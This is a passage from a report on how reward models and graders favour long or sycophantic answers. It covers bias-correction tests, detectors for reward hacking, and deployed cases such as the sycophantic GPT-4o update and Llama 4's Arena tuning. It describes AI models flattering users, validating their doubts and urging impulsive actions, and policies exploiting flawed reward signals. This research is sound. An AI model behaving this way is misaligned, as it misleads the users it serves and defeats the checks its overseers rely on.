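The theorem assumes bounded scores, features that do not duplicate one another, and a policy that solves the training problem exactly. It also assumes that the audit answers do not come from the policy the developer will optimise. If they do, and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ gives an estimate of what optimisation will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation is strong. At $\beta = 10$, an answer that scores one point more than another counts about 22,000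 times as much, so a handful of answers can determine the estimate.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be useful for prediction. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

Accuracy and win rates depend only on the order of the scores, so they also fail to detect changes in scale. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but doubles the strength of optimisation. In the earlier padding example, doubling the scores at $\beta = 10$ would raise the share of padded answers from 88% to 98%. Removing a bias from a reward model usually changes this scale, so a developer should report the standard deviation of the scores before and after.

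### What to measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues also prove which measurements are enough to tell the four results apart. The developer optimises the same policy twice, once against the original grader and once against the corrected one, then compares true quality and each unwanted feature between the two resulting policies. This half of the theory follows almost directly from the definitions. The practical difficulty is finding a trustworthy measure of quality and deciding which features to track.

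They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A clean result applies only to the features tracked. For example, when Miao and colleagues retested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty on other models, the remaining problem was excessive refusals, which a tester tracking only those three features could have missed.

If quality falls, the developer can try weaker corrections, for example 25%, 50% and 75% of the full one. If a partial correction improves quality, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as the link between length and the number of facts in an answer.

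Published work rarely includes these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of bias corrections, and none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own retest. Another twelve found better answers after optimisation but did not track a stated list of other biases.

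### Re-testing a length calibration

The retest covered the length correction by Huang and colleagues, which appeared earlier in the comparison with Fein and colleagues' projection. This method, post-hoc calibration, needs no retraining. It fits a smooth curve $\hat f(\ell)$ to the reward model's scores at each length, using nearby lengths for each point, and subtracts the curve from the scores:

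$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat f(\ell)$$

As that comparison showed, the calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval answers, but not the average correlation within prompts. The results for each reward model show what this meant for best-of-N:

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K | Win rate against uncorrected picks, AlpacaEval | Correct picks, GSM8K |
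|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

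The arrows run from before calibration to after it. After calibration, all four newer reward models scored longer answers lower on AlpacaEval, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, all four favoured longer answers more strongly than before.

The opposite signs make sense if the curve mostly reflects differences between prompts. Among open-ended prompts, those that call for long answers may also get higher scores, so the curve slopes upwards and subtracting it penalises length within each prompt. Hard mathematics problems probably draw long solutions with low scores, so the curve would slope downwards and subtracting it would reward length. Fitting the curve to differences among answers to the same prompt would avoid this, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend this approach for corrections in general.

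The calibration mostly had a small effect on the selected answers. Each reward model picked answers out of 64 with and without it, and the length-controlled win rates between the two sets of picks stayed within two points of 50%. The clearest harm was to AllenAI's model on GSM8K, where the share of correct picks, measured by an exact check of the answers, fell by 3.6 percentage points. The researchers used the calibration at its standard strength. Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust this, so tuning might have given better results.

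They also retested the projection by Fein and colleagues, which removes a length-related direction inside the reward model. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so they were comparing against their own method. On AlpacaEval, the projection improved the picks of four of the five models. With AllenAI's model, the within-prompt correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011, yet the corrected picks won only 46.2% of comparisons. Even the within-prompt correlation can therefore improve while the selected answers get worse.

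### Sycophantic answers can be shorter

Correcting for one bias is most likely to affect another when the two are correlated in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a correlation between length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the forum's users had judged the poster to be at fault.

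After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the author's behaviour were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). One likely reason is that polite disagreement takes more explanation than agreement. If so, a length penalty could encourage sycophancy, and a grader's preference for long answers could partly mask its preference for agreement.

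The link between sycophancy and length depends on how one measures sycophancy. The models also gave separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault, and whether a verdict sided with the author had no reliable relation to the length of the full answer. An AI grader labelled the answers for endorsement, and its labels matched the verdicts on only 72.1% of answers.

The direction of the link between length and sycophancy can also differ in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy also increased the other. In Lamparth and colleagues' own work, a length penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in when questioned, but giving in is not the same as endorsing someone's behaviour. Developers therefore have to measure the link in their own policy.

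### Cost and the choice of policy

Best-of-N is the easier form of the test to run because it requires no training. With 500 prompts and 64 answers to each, the policy writes 32,000 answers and the grader scores each one once. The tester can then draw subsets of each prompt's 64 scored answers to estimate results for every smaller $N$ and see whether agreement falls at first and then rises. Only the selected answers and a random comparison sample need quality checks.

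Best-of-N can select only from what the policy already writes. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a particular weakness, a sample of 64 answers will include one less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make such answers common once the policy has found one. This training costs more than best-of-N, particularly because results vary between runs, but a small test is affordable. Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments either through a paid model API or on a single rented GPU.

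The choice of policy affects what the test can find. A policy that almost never endorses false beliefs may produce a good result whatever the grader rewards. A policy instructed to flatter, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, shows what flattery the grader would accept but not how often ordinary training would produce it. The most relevant policy is the one the developer plans to train. Lamparth and colleagues recommend adding at least one policy from a different model family, because the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. They also advise measuring quality with a grader that doesn't share the criteria of the one under test.

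A developer who is already training a policy can monitor that run for reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested this in video games and simulated control tasks. One of their detectors tracks the correlation between the training reward and the true objective over the latest 50 time steps, and raises an alarm when it drops more than 0.5 below the expected level. Together, their six detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of reward hacking in 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The monitoring added less than 5% to the computation.

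In a game, the program can often calculate the true objective at every step. For language models, the developer would need to sample the policy's answers at each checkpoint and record the anchor for each one, along with its length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. If the grader's scores keep rising while the anchor stays flat, the developer can stop the run and examine what has changed in the answers. Shihab and colleagues did not test their detectors on AI graders, so the accuracy figures may not apply to them.

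## Biases found in deployed systems

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals behind the update and the tests that failed to stop it.

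### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

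Testing each change separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose the original reward puts the short answer about boiling water 1 point above the agreeable one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the short answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the agreeable answer 0.2 points ahead. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights or scores.

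The evidence before release was mixed:

| Evidence | Result | Could it reveal sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed prompts | Generally good | No, because no release test tracked it |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | Only if users disliked sycophantic answers |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Yes, but testers did not explicitly flag it |

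OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the release process. In OpenAI's account, the only warning about the update came from uneasy testers, some of whom were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

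The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the update had also added to the training reward. If users tend to vote for agreeable answers, more sycophancy would have raised the reward and improved the test results.

These votes also come from the person who wrote the prompt. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that having the same person write the prompt and label the answer causes sycophancy. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the votes and that the policy over-optimised against it, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in its account.

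OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

OpenAI's account establishes that the GPT‑4o update was sycophantic and that metrics were favourable before its release, but not which change caused the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it says only that each change may have played a part.

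Isolating the cause would require training versions with and without each change. OpenAI could test all eight combinations of the three changes on the same prompts, but neither statement reports such a comparison.

OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Outside research makes this suspected cause more plausible. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested how context affects models' answers, using two weeks of interactions from 38 users. Memory profiles, which summarise what a model knows about a user, produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even with synthetic context, so some of the effect may come from simply having more context.

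### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Human votes were also the grader in a dispute over Llama 4, which Meta launched in the same month. Meta's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. Meta released a different version to the public.

LMArena said on 8 April that Meta had customised the submitted model to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies. AiNews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

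A Meta spokesperson described the submitted model as a chat-optimised version the company had experimented with. Mark Zuckerberg later said, in an interview quoted by Willison, that the released version ranked lower because it wasn't tuned for the Arena. Meta therefore did not dispute that it had tuned the submitted model, and the disagreement was about whether "experimental chat version" was enough disclosure.

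Length and formatting seem to explain part of the experimental model's success. It fell from second place to fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. It still ranked well after this correction, so its tone or the content of its answers may also have helped.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog wrote that it was hard to find a Maverick answer that didn't open with praise such as "That's a very insightful question!" This is only one reader's impression, but if it's accurate, testers can't use the released votes to measure how much the praise helped, because almost no Maverick answers would lack it. They would have to remove the opening compliment from some answers and collect new votes.

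Private testing could have raised the score further. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta models on the Arena before the release of Llama 4. They found that some developers could test many versions and publish only the best result. This is similar to best-of-N sampling, except that voters choose among models instead of a reward model choosing among answers. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, by chance. If the versions differed, the developer would also be selecting for whatever voters rewarded, including length and flattery.

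Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They show that Meta could have selected a version in this way, but not how much selection contributed to Maverick's score.

### Sycophancy scores since the rollback

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first.

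OpenAI also began training against sycophancy directly, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the main model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

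The card's section on sycophancy does not say whether people or an AI grader assigned the scores, or how well they matched independent human judgements. For factual errors, the same card does report a check. People agreed with the AI grader on 75% of the claims it had extracted from answers, and OpenAI found that the grader was often right where they disagreed. (This check could not reveal errors in claims that the grader had failed to extract.)

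Checking a scorer matters more once its score becomes a training reward, because the policy may learn forms of sycophancy that the scorer misses. Suppose the true rate of sycophantic answers halves from 10% to 5%, but the share of them that the scorer catches also falls, from 80% to 50%. With no false alarms, the measured rate falls from 8% to 2.5%, an apparent 69% reduction. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scorer for training and evaluation, so readers can't tell how far this problem applies to GPT-5.

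Later disclosures cover problems related to sycophancy more than sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests of emotional reliance, scored by AI graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on emotional reliance, but its main sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment give no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally.

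Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). The quoted passage gives no error rates for the classifier. If, for example, it detected 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true rates would be about 5% overall, 44% for spirituality and 27% for relationships. Such errors would not remove the difference between topics, unless the classifier mistakes ordinary warmth for sycophancy more often in conversations about spirituality.

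### An audit of a reward signal

OpenAI found a different bias in its own models, which increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. Its audit, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which encouraged playful language.

The first clue came from usage data, in which the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then compared the rewards for answers to the same training task that did and did not mention the creatures. The Nerdy reward favoured answers that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

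Comparing answers to the same task avoids the problem with pooled correlations, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. OpenAI does not report the size of the difference in reward or a test with counterfactual pairs.

The habit of using creature words spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had rewarded for it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's training data. It removed the reward signal and filtered out such examples, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then.

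Developers could audit their reward signals for length in the same way, and for sycophancy once they had labelled the answers for agreement.

### Length-adjusted health scores

For length, the clearest disclosures concern a benchmark rather than a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that HealthBench can favour longer answers, partly because they have more chances to meet the criteria in its rubrics. OpenAI therefore reports an adjusted score alongside the original:

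$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - p\,\frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

Here $s$ is the original score out of 100, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $p$ is the penalty in points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The value of $p$ is 2.99 on the main HealthBench test, 3.92 on its harder subset and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions.

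The adjustment changes the ranking of OpenAI's own models on the main test:

| Model | Average characters | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest original score and the lowest adjusted one. GPT-6 Astra scores 6.2 points below GPT-5 before the adjustment and 0.6 points above it afterwards. On HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI now considers more informative, Astra leads GPT-5 by more than 17 points with or without the adjustment.

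OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. This is better than comparing different models, but like other length corrections, it can remove credit for useful detail. GPT-5.1's 13-point loss therefore does not mean its extra text was worthless. OpenAI does not say in the cards' health sections whether the graders it uses in training favour long answers.

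Other developers have adopted the adjustment, and their results depend heavily on the size of the penalty. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model for clinical use lengthened its answers by about 1,800 characters and raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points, or 4.6 after adjustment. The adjustment used OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench Professional, 1.47 points. OpenAI's penalty for the main HealthBench test would have subtracted about 10.8 points and erased the gain. However, *MeditronFO* used a different AI grader, so neither penalty necessarily fits.

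The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses OpenAI's length penalty for each test. On the harder subset, KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and the penalty lowered its score by roughly 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 1,700 characters, and its score rose slightly. According to the report, KMed-31B's training did not explicitly limit length.

Once a length penalty is public, developers can design systems around it. *MDIA* (2026), a medical system made up of several AI agents, added a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters to its prompts, partly because its answers below 2,000 characters had scored worst. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. On HealthBench Professional, this reduction raises the adjusted score by 4.7 points even if the original score stays the same. OpenAI says it does not describe the penalty in its own models' prompts, so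 a comparison of adjusted scores alone could favour a system like *MDIA*. Publishing the original score and average length beside each adjusted score, as OpenAI does, lets readers see how much of a lead comes from shorter answers.
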